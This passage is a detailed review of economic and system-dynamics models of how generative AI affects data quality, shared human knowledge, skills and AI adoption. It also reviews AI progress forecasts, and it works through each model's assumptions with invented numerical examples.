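Bos and Bosi's basic model fixes how much people rely on AI. In *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026), a working paper posted on Zhifeng Cai's website, producers decide this for themselves each period. Each producer guesses a moving target, such as what customers will want, and a closer guess makes a better product. A producer who works without AI uses public information and their own fresh information. An AI system has the public information, some fresh information and a record of producers' past actions. What producers do this period, with or without AI, then becomes part of that record.

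This gives a loop of four links. Better data makes AI more productive, higher productivity leads more producers to adopt it, adoption changes the mix of new data, and that change can raise or lower the quality of the data as a whole.

In the model, the quality of information is its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. Let S be the precision of public information, D that of the historical record, H that of the fresh information a human finds, and A that of the fresh information an AI system finds. The best guess weights each source in proportion to its precision, so fresh information gets a weight of H/(S + H) in a human's action and A/(S + A + D) in an AI system's action. Only the fresh part of an action adds to the record, since the rest is already there. Because the record is noisy, the precision added is proportional to the square of the weight on fresh information.

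If S, H and A are each 1 and D is 2 (invented values), the weight on new information is 1/2 in human work and 1/4 in AI work. An AI action then adds only a quarter as much to the record as a human action, even though both find the same amount of new information. AI relies heavily on what the record already contains, and more so as the record improves. More AI use lowers data quality whenever A/H is below (S + D)/S, which is 3 here, so AI would have to find three times as much new information as a human to avoid lowering data quality.

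In this model, the data AI produces is uninformative but not false. The AI system distinguishes human records from AI records and weights each correctly. Data quality falls because AI work displaces human work that would have produced more informative data. In Bos and Bosi's network, by contrast, people and AI mislead each other.

### Three regimes

If AI finds much more new information than people do, the loop is reinforcing and can have two resting states. When the data is poor, few producers use AI and the data stays poor, while when it is good, most use AI and it stays good. The paper illustrates this with AlphaGo, a Go-playing program trained partly on human games, and its successor AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself. In the simulation, a 5 per cent cut in the cost of AI removes the lower resting state, and adoption goes from zero to 100 per cent. However, the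 published settings do not fit this case well. They give AI 100 times as much fresh information as people, but by the paper's formula a human record is still between about 1.2 and 3 times as informative as an AI record over the range the simulation covers. The model allows a tipping point, but this simulation is weak evidence for it.

When human and AI information are of similar quality, a change in adoption hardly affects the data, and the economy settles at a single stable level.

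If AI information is much worse than human information, the loop is balancing. When data is good, producers switch to AI, but their output adds little to the record, so AI becomes less useful and some producers return to human work. Data quality can then rise and fall in cycles, particularly if producers have similar labour costs and so switch at nearly the same time. The cycles last only if a small rise in data quality causes a larger fall in the next period, which means a loop gain below −1. With a gain between −1 and 0, each swing is smaller than the one before.

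### The 8 per cent calibration

To find out which regime describes current generative AI, the paper uses experiments in which researchers repeatedly trained image generators on their own output. It sets A/H so that the simulated AI deteriorates as much as the real generators did. Even the mildest deterioration in these experiments implies that AI's fresh information is only 8 per cent as precise as a human's.

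The gap between human and AI records is much wider than this figure suggests. The calibration sets public information (S) to zero, so human actions consist entirely of fresh information, while AI puts a weight of only 8/(8 + D) on its own fresh information. Across the simulated range of D, an AI record adds only about 0.6 to 1.5 per cent as much information as a human one. Setting S to zero also guarantees that AI use lowers data quality whatever the value of A, so the 8 per cent affects only how far quality falls. In a robustness check, the results barely change when S is positive and the other values are recalibrated to match.

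The main simulation starts without AI, then lowers the cost of AI once. Adoption rises to nearly 100 per cent, data quality falls from about 94 to below 60, and AI loses part of its advantage. Adoption then settles at about 70 per cent according to the paper's introduction, or about 75 per cent according to its detailed results, so people regain between a quarter and a third of the work that first went to AI. The paper's policy calculations treat one period as roughly ten years, and on that scale the fall in adoption would take decades.

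This result needs two large qualifications if it is read as a forecast. First, in the model, AI changes only through its data after the initial cut in cost. If developers kept improving AI in other ways, worse data might slow its progress without reducing adoption. Second, the calibration applies evidence about image generators to producers throughout an economy. The paper acknowledges that AI may contribute far more new information in fields such as protein structure prediction, and that systems trained to reason may be increasing that contribution elsewhere.

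### Why the best policy can be a tax or a subsidy

A producer who adopts AI benefits now, while the loss of data quality falls on everyone who uses AI later. Under perfect competition, the price of AI equals its cost of production and leaves out this loss, so producers use too much AI, which a tax can correct.

A monopolist charges more than its cost, and one that looks ahead charges even more, because better data will make its future product easier to sell. In the paper's simulations, the price is so high that producers use less AI than would be best for society.

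Suppose an AI service costs $10 to provide and each use does $2 of damage to the common data. Buyers should then pay $12. Competing firms charge $10, so the right tax is $2. If a monopolist charges $15, the government instead needs a subsidy that lowers the price by $3. The subsidy would have to allow for the monopolist changing its price in response. In the simulations, the subsidy is largest in the early years.

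In the model, a tax is justified under competition whenever AI use lowers data quality, but whether a subsidy is justified under monopoly depends on the calibrated numbers. If AI did more damage to the data, even a monopolist might charge too little. Most AI markets lie between these two extremes. When several firms compete and none looks ahead, the markup in the model shrinks as the number of firms grows, so at some point the best policy switches from a subsidy to a tax. The paper's results for the two extremes are not enough to determine which side of that point the industry is on now.

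The second policy the paper considers is a limit on how much historical data AI can use. AI would then have to rely more on fresh information, and its output would add more to the record. The limit makes AI less accurate in the short run, but in the model it can still raise welfare, especially when AI output does the most damage to the data.

### AI use as a social dilemma

*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) examines a loss to people who work together. In its model, two partners share the benefits of a joint product. Each can do the work, hand it to AI or do nothing. AI takes less effort than human work and is at best equally good, but its quality falls as more people use it. People gradually copy whichever choice brings a greater net benefit.

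In an invented example, human work is worth 5 to each of two partners and takes the one who does it 4 units of effort. Without AI everyone works, and each person gains 5 + 5 − 4 = 6. Using AI takes only 2 units of effort, so the first person to switch gains 5 + 5 − 2 = 8, and others follow. Suppose the value of AI work to each partner falls steadily by 4 as use goes from nobody to everybody. Once half the population uses AI, its work is worth 3 to each partner. The user saves 2 in effort and loses 2 in quality, so nobody has a reason to switch either way. But the user's partner also loses 2 and saves nothing, so everyone now gains 5 on average, compared with 6 before AI existed.

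Baumann and colleagues prove that this always happens when human and AI work coexist at a stable level, in a task that people would do without AI. The proof works for any pattern in which AI quality falls with use, so it does not need the straight line of the example. Other kinds of task have different outcomes:

| Would people do the task without AI? | Loss of AI quality | Long-run outcome | Effect on welfare |
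|---|---|---|---|
| no | weak | everyone uses AI | gain |
| no | strong | some use AI, others do nothing | gain |
| yes | weak | everyone uses AI | gain if the saving in effort exceeds the loss of quality |
| yes | strong | some use AI, others do the work | always a loss |

They suggest automated transcription as an example of the first row, and poetry, journalism and scientific research as examples of the last.

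The loss in the last row arises because other people share in the benefit of the worker's output. If the worker kept the whole benefit, people would still adopt AI until the loss of quality cancelled the saving, but nobody else would lose anything and welfare would return to its original level. Baumann and colleagues defend the assumption that benefits are shared by arguing that even work done alone almost always benefits somebody else.

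They conclude that society would be better off without AI in such tasks. That is correct if the only alternative is unrestricted use, but by their own formulas, limiting use would be slightly better than banning it. If quality falls in a straight line, the best level of use is a quarter of the level people reach on their own. In the example, that is 12.5 per cent of the population, and the average gain would be 6.125. The model also leaves out people who use AI to improve their own work, because each person in it chooses either AI or their own work.

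Habit can spread the loss from one task to another. Baumann and colleagues add a version in which people divide their time between routine work, where AI helps, and creative work, where it does harm, and must make the same choice about using AI in both. With their parameter values, welfare is 0.12 lower with AI than without it when people do only creative work. When routine work takes up 56 per cent of their time, welfare is 0.75 lower, because more people have taken up AI and brought it into their creative work. Above 62.5 per cent, people without AI would stop working, and welfare is 0.8 higher with AI. A regulator who assessed each task separately would miss this interaction. A weaker version of the effect appears even if people can choose separately for each task, provided that switching between methods carries some penalty.

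Baumann and colleagues recommend weakening the loop by detecting AI content and labelling its origin, so that developers can keep it out of training data or at least track it. They also want to preserve rewards for human work where that work matters most.

### AI that combines people's beliefs

In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin, Ozdaglar and Siderius (2026) study an AI system that combines the beliefs of a population. Bos and Bosi describe the model as a DeGroot network with an AI aggregator, in which AI output and people's beliefs influence each other. In a DeGroot network, each person repeatedly replaces their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs they hear. If everyone is connected, they eventually agree, and the belief they settle on depends on how much influence each person has.

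An invented example shows how an aggregator can change the result even if it makes no mistakes. Ten people listen equally to everyone, including themselves, so each has 10 per cent of the influence on the final belief. Suppose they then take 30 per cent of their information from an AI system, and one of them wrote half of the text it learns from. That person's influence rises to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 50 = 22 per cent. If the ten start with independent errors of similar size, the expected squared error of the final belief rises by about 16 per cent, because one person's errors count for more and the others' errors cancel them less well.

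Nothing grows from round to round in this model. People agree on a slightly worse answer, and the dominant eigenvalue would not show this, because it is 1 with or without the AI in a network that only averages beliefs.

### What each model holds fixed

| Model | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Bos and Bosi | errors in society and in AI | AI's share of information and, in the basic version, checking |
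| *Generative AI and Data Quality* | data quality and adoption | human ability and the precision of AI's fresh information |
| Baumann and colleagues | how many people work, use AI or do nothing | the value and cost of human work |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | beliefs and AI output | the averaging rule of a DeGroot network |

Bos and Bosi assume a fixed AI share, so nobody in their model abandons an AI system that gets worse. In *Generative AI and Data Quality* and in the model by Baumann and colleagues, people can abandon it, which limits the damage. Letting people do this in Bos and Bosi's network might make matters worse. With α at 1.4, the society that gets 60 per cent of its information from AI is stable. If people lost trust and halved that share, they would hear more from one another, m + b would rise from 0.928 to 1.024, and errors would start to grow. Giving up AI is therefore a safeguard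 if people replace it with their own observations of the world rather than with information from one another, which repeats existing mistakes.

The models also differ in how quickly reducing AI use would help. In Baumann and colleagues' model, AI quality depends only on how many people currently use AI, so it recovers as soon as they stop. In *Generative AI and Data Quality*, data quality is a stock that new human work has to rebuild over several periods. In both models, people who give up AI can do the work as well as they did before adopting it.

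## Models in which people learn and contribute less

In four other models, human knowledge can shrink because people who rely on AI learn, practise or share less. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) give the most detailed account in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. Two of them also worked on the AI aggregation model described above, but the two models are separate.

### One effort, two kinds of knowledge

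General knowledge is what a community shares, such as how diseases work. Context-specific knowledge concerns a single case, such as one patient's symptoms. A good decision needs both. The model makes the extreme assumption that the details of a case are worth nothing to someone without the general knowledge to interpret them.

The effort people put into learning produces both a private signal about their own case and a public signal that adds a little to what everyone knows. For example, a software engineer who traces a rare bug repairs their own system, while a public write-up of the fix mostly helps other people. Each person's contribution barely changes the shared stock of knowledge, so people choose their effort based only on the value of the private signal. Economists call this a learning externality. Because part of the benefit of learning goes to others, people learn less than would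 be best for everyone, even without AI.

In the basic model, AI gives advice only about the individual case. More accurate advice reduces what a person gains from working out the case themselves, so AI replaces effort. Shared knowledge increases that gain. For example, someone who understands medicine gains more from studying a patient.

The result is a reinforcing loop between people, in which more shared knowledge encourages more effort, and that effort adds to shared knowledge. AI weakens this loop but is not part of it, because its accuracy is fixed in the model and does not fall when people know less.

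### How shared knowledge grows and fades

Acemoglu and colleagues measure shared knowledge by its precision, X (again 1 divided by the variance of the error). Old knowledge loses value as the world changes, for example when new diseases appear. If effort adds a to precision in one period, and change in the world then adds v to the variance, the law of motion is

1/(new X) = 1/(X + a) + v.

With invented values of X = 4, a = 1 and v = 0.05, effort raises precision from 4 to 5, which lowers the variance to 0.2. Change in the world then raises the variance to 0.25. This returns precision to 4, so 4 is a resting state. If effort halved permanently, the resting state would fall to about 2.9.

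But effort would fall further, because a loss of shared knowledge makes learning less worthwhile. How much further depends on the elasticity of effort with respect to its return.

Whether X can decline all the way to zero depends on whether the elasticity of effort with respect to its return is above or below 4. When X is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X squared. The return to effort is proportional to the chance of getting the general part of a decision right, which varies with the square root of X. So if X falls to a quarter of its level, maintaining it takes a sixteenth of the effort, while the return to effort halves. With an elasticity of 2, effort falls only to a quarter, so as X declines, effort eventually exceeds what is needed to maintain it and knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 5, effort falls to 1/32, and once X is below some level, knowledge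 cannot recover.

| Elasticity of effort | Accuracy of AI advice | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
| below 4 | any | one stable level of shared knowledge, lower when AI is more accurate |
| above 4 | below a threshold | a high level or zero, depending on the starting point |
| above 4 | above the threshold | zero |

Acemoglu and colleagues call the outcome in the last row "complete collapse". In the middle row, a society that starts above a tipping point ends at the high level, and one that starts below it loses its shared knowledge.

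The boundary of 4 depends on the details of the model. It would be 8 if public contributions rose only with the square root of effort. The resting state at exactly zero is even more sensitive to those details, because it requires context-specific knowledge to be worthless on its own. If that knowledge had even a little value on its own, people would still make some effort after general knowledge had gone, which would start to rebuild it. General knowledge might then get stuck at a low level, but not at zero.

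### Why better advice can help now and harm later

The next table continues the invented example with an elasticity of 5. Without learning or AI, people know their own case with a precision of 1. Each unit of effort adds 4 to that precision and, once everyone's contributions are pooled, 10 to shared knowledge. The payoff is the chance of getting both parts of a decision right, minus the cost of effort.

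| Precision of AI advice | High resting state of shared knowledge | Tipping point | Long-run payoff from the high state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0.0003 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.006 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | none | none | 0 |

Moderately accurate AI advice is slightly better than none, but the payoff peaks at a precision of around 0.3. The high-knowledge state disappears at a precision of about 0.73. Shared knowledge is still about 0.5 just before that point, so a small further increase in precision eventually reduces it to zero.

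In one example, AI with a precision of 0.8 arrives in a society that has never used it. The first users cut their effort by more than 80 per cent, yet their payoff rises from 0.68 to 0.79 because they inherit the knowledge that earlier people built up. About ten successive groups do better than they would have without AI. Every later group does worse, and the payoff falls towards zero. A trial with the first users would correctly show a benefit but would miss the later loss.

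### Better pooling or less precise advice

Pooling means making what one person learns available to others through, for example, open repositories, professional networks or search engines. In the model, better pooling always raises welfare. It increases shared knowledge, which makes effort more worthwhile, and it lowers the tipping point. In the example, doubling the number of people who pool their knowledge raises the collapse threshold from 0.73 to about 0.92. With AI advice at 0.8, shared knowledge can then settle at about 1.7.

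The returns to pooling diminish quickly, however. In very large communities, the threshold rises only with the logarithm of the number of people, so each doubling of the community raises it by the same amount. AI could also improve pooling, but in an extension of the model, shared knowledge still vanishes as AI approaches perfect accuracy unless pooling improves fast enough.

The other policy is to make AI advice less precise. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a regulator may need to do this in two phases. Suppose shared knowledge in the example has fallen to 0.1 and the regulator caps AI precision at 0.7. The tipping point under that cap is 0.24, so knowledge keeps falling. If the regulator first suspends AI advice, the tipping point drops to 0.0003 and knowledge starts to recover. Once knowledge passes 0.24, the regulator can allow AI advice again under the cap, though the best cap would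 be nearer 0.3.

The case for this policy depends on the model's measure of welfare, which is the average over an unlimited future. Real users would bear losses during a suspension, but losses over any finite period don't change that average.

A cap also leaves little room for error, because in very large communities where collapse is possible, the best precision is more than 80 per cent of the collapse threshold. A cap set a quarter too high would cross it. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that a cap would be hard to enforce, since no developer has an incentive to make its own product worse and accuracy is hard to specify or to verify across countries. They consider better pooling far more promising. Fetzer, in *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, doubts that markets will provide better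 pooling, because markets reward private predictions and advice more than validation and public reasoning.

### Older people who pass on what they know

Everyone in the model is alike and lives for one period. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that this leaves out older people whose main contribution is to pass on knowledge. She cites anthropological work which found that, in every human population studied, about a third of adult women are past childbearing age and still economically productive. Experienced practitioners who train others do so to help them or for professional standing, so accurate AI advice doesn't remove the reason to teach.

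In the equations, such people add a fixed amount to shared knowledge each period, whatever learners do, so shared knowledge cannot settle at zero. Robbins notes that Acemoglu and colleagues prove the same result for a steady supply of knowledge from AI. They also mention that compulsory medical training maintains a minimum level of learning, but they treat it as making effort less elastic and do not add a second kind of person.

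The objection overturns the result of total collapse, at least while the supply lasts. But today's older experts learned mostly without AI when they were young. If young people now learn less, future experts will have less to pass on, and the supply will shrink decades later. A model with overlapping generations could show whether the supply would then stabilise, but Robbins doesn't build one.

### AI that adds general knowledge

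Kallel and El Louadi argue that the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge is the most open to challenge. AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, has added to the knowledge available to all biologists. AI can also help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report, so the same effort adds more to general knowledge.

An extension in the original paper partly addresses this objection. If AI supplies some general knowledge of its own each period, shared knowledge never reaches zero, but more accurate advice still lowers it. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (MIT Stone Center, 2026), a summary from the centre that published the paper, likewise says that knowledge is less prone to collapse in this case but still erodes unless AI's contribution is very strong.

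Shared knowledge can shrink without making people worse off. Suppose AI in the example gives advice with a precision of 0.8 and also adds 0.1 to shared knowledge each period, about a tenth of what people added before AI. Shared knowledge settles at about 1.9, less than half its original level, but the long-run payoff is 0.68, the same as without AI. If AI adds 0.5, shared knowledge settles at about 3.3 and the payoff rises to 0.76. A fairly small contribution from AI can therefore turn a large loss into a gain, provided it is accurate and people can understand it.

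### What would test the argument

The analysis by Acemoglu and colleagues is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show whether any profession is near the threshold. Kallel and El Louadi propose estimating how effort responds to AI by comparing teams, firms or regions that adopt AI assistants at different times. Researchers would track public contributions and distinguish people who contribute less from people who stop altogether.

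However, Kallel and El Louadi define elasticity as the response of effort to AI accuracy, while the boundary of 4 applies to the response of effort to its own return. An estimate of their elasticity therefore could not be compared directly with that boundary.

Kallel and El Louadi also expect AI's advice to become less reliable once people contribute too little, and regard this as the model's most distinctive prediction. In the original equations, though, AI's accuracy never changes, and its advice loses value because people no longer know enough to use it. Finding that AI remained accurate would therefore count against their version but not against the original.

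Two of their other tests apply to both versions. The argument weakens or fails if people spend the time that AI saves on work that adds to public knowledge. It also weakens if contributions have merely moved from public forums to places where others can still learn from them. Falling activity on question-and-answer sites does not rule this out.

### AI output that drifts to the centre

Shared knowledge can also become narrower. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) starts from the premise that language models tend to produce text near the centre of what is known and leave out rare ideas. In its model, learners choose between traditional methods, which cover the full range of knowledge, and a cheaper AI-assisted process that covers only the middle. In a simulation with assumed settings, a 20 per cent discount on AI left public beliefs 2.3 times as far from the truth as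 they were with no discount.

The harm depends on whether learners recognise that rare knowledge is valuable. Those who do can still make the full effort to acquire it, whereas an AI system does not choose its training data. Accurate AI does no harm in this model if it also covers unusual cases, but in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, greater accuracy causes the harm.

### Cognition, data quality and capability

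Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, link human cognitive capacity, the quality of collective data, and the capability of AI models. In their model, greater cognitive capacity improves the data and better data improves AI capability, but reliance on AI reduces cognitive capacity and pollutes the data. They describe an enhancement regime in which all three variables rise, a fragile equilibrium, and a degenerative regime in which cognitive capacity and data quality fall. They claim that the system switches to the degenerative regime when reliance on AI passes a critical level.

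The published equations do not support such a switch. Reliance is a fixed parameter, and AI capability does not appear in the equation for human capacity, so the two do not form a feedback loop. The only loop between variables is a balancing one, in which better data raises capability and wider AI output then lowers data quality. For any positive level of reliance, the equations have one equilibrium, which is always stable and shifts smoothly as reliance increases.

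A steady outside boost to AI capability, a recommended remedy, also fails in these equations. The extra output degrades the data until the gain is gone, so capability ends at the same long-run level with lower data quality. Wu and colleagues call the model conceptual and estimate none of its parameters. A tipping point might appear if reliance rose with capability, but the model does not assume that it does.

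### Skills, habits and lock-in

In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) model each person's private skill instead of shared knowledge. People either work alone or use AI, and they tend to copy others who do better. The payoff from working alone is proportional to a person's skill, which rises with practice and falls towards a minimum when they use AI. The payoff from AI is the same for everyone but falls as more people use it, because their work becomes more alike and less original.

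As AI use spreads, average skill falls and working alone becomes less attractive, so more people use AI (a reinforcing loop). Originality also falls, which discourages further AI use (a balancing loop). If the loss of skill outweighs the loss of originality, and people seldom switch at random, there can be two stable states: low AI use with high skill, and high AI use with low skill.

The model then shows hysteresis, meaning that undoing a change takes a larger shift in conditions than the one that caused it. In one illustrative case, fully skilled work is worth 1, and each user loses 0.25 in originality when everyone uses AI. In a version that tracks only averages, AI use jumps when AI's basic benefit rises above about 0.92 and falls back only when it drops below about 0.33.

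Tracking individuals narrows that range to between about 0.79 and 0.96, if skills change about as fast as habits. People who still work alone stay in practice, so their work remains attractive even when average skill is low. If habits last longer, lock-in weakens further, but the population splits into highly skilled people and people who depend on AI, which can't be seen from average skill.

Making AI output more varied reduces the loss of originality, but that loss also holds back AI use, so reducing it strengthens the lock-in. When Frigerio and colleagues cut the loss from 0.25 to 0.10, the benefit of AI at which people return to working alone falls from 0.79 to 0.65, while the point at which they switch to AI hardly changes. Tools that keep users practising weaken the lock-in directly, and some experiments on learning with AI suggest that such tools are possible.

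Frigerio and colleagues chose the model's parameters for illustration, but they cite earlier estimates that unused cognitive skills halve within weeks to months. They suggest combining such estimates with records of how long people keep the same habits of AI use. In the model, AI performance is fixed and anyone can regain full skill through practice, so lock-in comes from people's choices and not from a permanent loss of ability.

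| Model | What changes | Long-run outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | shared knowledge and effort | one positive level, a tipping point between a high level and zero, or collapse to zero |
| Peterson | public beliefs and the choice of source | beliefs near the truth, or beliefs narrowed towards the centre |
| Wu and colleagues | human capacity, data quality and AI capability | three regimes according to the paper, but one stable state in its equations |
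| Frigerio and colleagues | share of AI users, average skill and the skill gap between users and non-users | one stable state, or two with hysteresis |

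## Simulations and causal maps built on expert judgement

The models described so far have only a few variables, which makes their equations easy to solve. The future of AI also depends on politics, public opinion and fear of losses, which are much harder to measure. Modellers who include these factors have to judge for themselves which links exist and how strong they are.

### A system dynamics model for pausing AI

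In *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues describe building a model that connects progress in AI, harm to the public and regulation. They began with causal stories, plain-English accounts of feedback loops. In one, AI becomes important to the economy, this funds lobbying against a pause, and the lobbying lets AI progress continue. One group checked the stories against published research, and another drew them as maps with arrows from causes to effects.

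The team then turned the maps into stocks and flows in Insight Maker, a simulation tool, which meant writing an equation with numerical values for each arrow. Few of the quantities have a natural unit, so the team put them all on a scale from 0 to 1. A capability of 1 means full artificial general intelligence, at which point many of the model's assumptions no longer hold. The model also replaces sudden scandals with a smooth "incident rate", although public anger often follows single headline events.

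The simulation produces a path for each quantity, and users can change the settings to match their own beliefs. Whenever a path looked implausible, WillPetillo and colleagues reconsidered the logic behind it. Modellers normally finish with a sensitivity test, in which they vary the settings over reasonable ranges to see which results still hold. The team postponed this test because they lacked the time and tools.

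Their main finding is that harm from AI leads to regulation only through many steps, each of which loses some of the pressure to regulate and adds delay. If five steps each pass on 70 per cent of the pressure (an invented figure), only 17 per cent gets through. Removing the loss from one step raises this to 24 per cent. The team therefore thinks modest transparency laws could matter more than they appear to if they help governments respond sooner to incidents. A step can also amplify the pressure, for example if the public overreacts to an incident.

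A smaller side model shows when limits on AI can stop a self-reinforcing rise in capability. What matters is whether the gap between capability and the limits adds more to the limits than to capability. A simple version with invented numbers behaves in the same way. Capability starts at 10 and the limits at 0, and each year capability rises by 20 per cent of the gap:

| Yearly rise in limits, as a share of the gap | Capability after 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
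|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42 | 125 | 895 |
| 20% | 30 | 50 | 90 |
| 30% | 23 | 28 | 30 |

In this version the limits respond immediately. If regulators instead react to the gap as it was five years earlier, they do nothing for the first five years, and capability in the last row climbs to about 84 before the limits catch up. A fast response rate alone is therefore not sufficient, given the delays the team finds at every step.

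WillPetillo and colleagues call the simulated paths "somewhat arbitrary" because they rest on so many uncertain and controversial assumptions. They use the paths mainly to check that the model is consistent. Since they revised the model whenever its output looked wrong to them, a plausible path is not evidence that the model is right. They consider the model valuable because it makes people state their assumptions precisely, and they present it primarily as an educational resource.

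Some modellers draw a causal map without quantifying it. *Societal Change in the Age of AI* combines a literature review with six expert consultations to map loops that link AI adoption with investment, inequality and security. It concludes that social inclusion would stabilise the system, but it leaves quantification and testing to future research. Without numbers, a map can show that inclusion counteracts the harmful loops, but not whether the effect is strong enough to stabilise the system.

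### Why a good fit with the past proves little

Models with different structures can fit the same past data and then diverge, though comparing a model with past data still seems a better test than asking whether its output looks plausible. In an invented example, the web has 35 AI pages and 65 human pages, and human pages fall by 10 per cent a year. In one model, AI pages grow by 30 per cent a year. In the other, their growth rate starts at 30 per cent and falls in proportion to the number of human pages, perhaps because AI systems have less new material to draw on.

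| Year | Human pages | AI pages, constant growth | AI pages, weakening growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 35 | 35 |
| 1 | 59 | 46 | 46 |
| 2 | 53 | 59 | 58 |
| 3 | 47 | 77 | 72 |
| 10 | 23 | 483 | 206 |

After three years the models differ by only 7 per cent, which an imperfect detector of AI text could easily miss. After ten years one gives more than twice as many AI pages as the other. AI pages eventually level off at about 570 in the second model but grow without limit in the first.

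Modellers also usually adjust their settings to fit the data, which makes the two structures even harder to tell apart. Suppose the second model is correct, but a modeller assumes constant growth and chooses a rate of 27 per cent. The forecast stays within about 2 per cent of the true figures for the first three years, but by year ten it predicts 382 AI pages when the true number is 206.

Measuring the share of pages that are AI pages, rather than their number, can also hide the difference between the two models. After three years the share is 62 per cent in the first model and 60 per cent in the second. Even after ten years the shares are still close, at 96 and 90 per cent, although the numbers of AI pages differ greatly.

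### Firms played by a language model

System dynamics tracks totals, such as the overall level of public concern. An agent-based simulation tracks individual people or firms, and the totals emerge from how they act and affect one another. Modellers have traditionally written a rule for each decision, but some now let a language model decide. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, August 2026) uses a language model to decide whether each of 300 simulated firms adopts AI and whether it insures against the AI's mistakes.

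The simulation covers 300 days, with a round of decisions every three days. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, receives a summary of each firm's finances, past losses and neighbours, along with offers from three of four AI vendors. It outputs a decision and a score. To generate realistic mistakes, the team had an AI agent carry out about 68,000 office tasks, such as tidying folders and drafting emails. A fixed formula then converted the mistakes into financial losses.

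Two feedback loops affect AI adoption. In the reinforcing loop, firms are more willing to adopt AI when their neighbours have done so. In the balancing loop, wider use brings more losses, which cause panic that spreads between firms and discourages adoption. Insurance weakens the balancing loop by paying part of the losses.

The team ran the simulation three times with insurance and three times without, using the same firms and the same AI mistakes in each pair of runs. At the end, an average of 84.4 per cent of firms used AI in the runs with insurance, compared with 75.0 per cent in the runs without. The gap was 5.9, 13.4 and 8.9 percentage points in the three pairs. There were 13 bankruptcies in total in the runs without insurance and 4 in the runs with it.

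The firms' choices are less free than this design suggests. The program accepts a decision to adopt AI only if the language model's score clears a threshold, which the team set with a formula and included in the model's prompt. One part of the formula lowers the threshold over time, whatever the firms experience. This helps produce the S-shaped spread of AI that the team presents as a sign of realism.

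The formula also favours adoption when insurance is available. Without insurance, it reduces the weight of neighbours' adoption by 20 per cent. With insurance, the reduction is smaller and shrinks as more neighbours buy cover. Part of the gap in adoption therefore comes from this assumption, and the published comparison doesn't show how large that part is.

In another test, Yuan and colleagues replaced the language model with fixed rules. The rule-based firms could also buy insurance, but only 41 per cent had cover at the end, compared with 82 per cent of the language-model firms. An average of 4.7 rule-based firms went bankrupt per run, slightly more than the 4.3 among language-model firms with no insurance. The benefit of insurance therefore depends heavily on how firms make decisions, and the simulation cannot show which set of firms behaves more like real ones.

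The team also changed one setting at a time in 14 further comparisons, and insurance raised adoption in all of them, by between 3.9 and 12.6 points. Within this program, the direction of the effect is fairly stable, but its size varies widely. With the same random starting point, both a sparser and a denser network of firms roughly doubled the gap, from 5.9 to more than 12 points, which suggests that chance has a large influence.

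Yuan and colleagues compare their results with general patterns from earlier research, such as higher adoption among large firms, but they do not test the effect of insurance against data from a real AI insurance market. They call the study a "controlled proof of concept" and note that it leaves out several important problems: insured firms might become less careful, insurers might delay or dispute claims, and a fault in one vendor's AI might hit many firms at once.

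### How forecasters include feedback

Forecasters must also choose how to model feedback loops. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will fully automate coding and how fast AI will progress afterwards. It put full automation three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because the group now judged that one feedback loop, AI speeding up AI research, would be weaker before that point.

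The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

AI Futures Project originally estimated the distance to the milestone from METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete. In August 2026 it added two methods, one based on coding uplift and one on revenue. Coding uplift is how many times faster engineers work with AI. The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from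 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

Replacing one of these estimates at a time with another figure that the group discusses shows how much depends on judgement:

| Estimate changed | Months to the milestone |
|---|---|
| none | 21 |
| uplift today is 4, from a survey of Anthropic staff | 13 |
| uplift today is 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | 44 |
| doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 |
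| milestone needs an uplift of 32 | 25 |

The group's full model adds feedback. As AI automates more coding, it speeds up AI research, so uplift grows faster. The August version also accounts for the time developers need to train a new model before they can benefit from better software. This delay makes very rapid progress after the milestone less likely.

For the revenue method, the forecasters estimate how much the leading AI company will earn when it reaches the milestone. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about 17 per cent per point. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, 7 per cent per point would be enough for the economic loop to make up the shortfall in the research loop. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because revenue also rises when a company uses more of its computing power to serve customers or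 increases its margins.

The model uses revenue as a gauge of progress and takes future computing power from a separate set of estimates, so it omits the loop in which higher revenue buys more chips. It also does not treat data separately. One forecaster, Eli Lifland, expects that including data would delay the milestone, at least if synthetic data cannot fully replace other data. The forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which rules out the political response central to the model for pausing AI.

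All three methods give similar dates, which Kokotajlo takes as some reason for greater confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because the same people chose the inputs to all three. The group acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. Lifland also saw results from the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift estimates.

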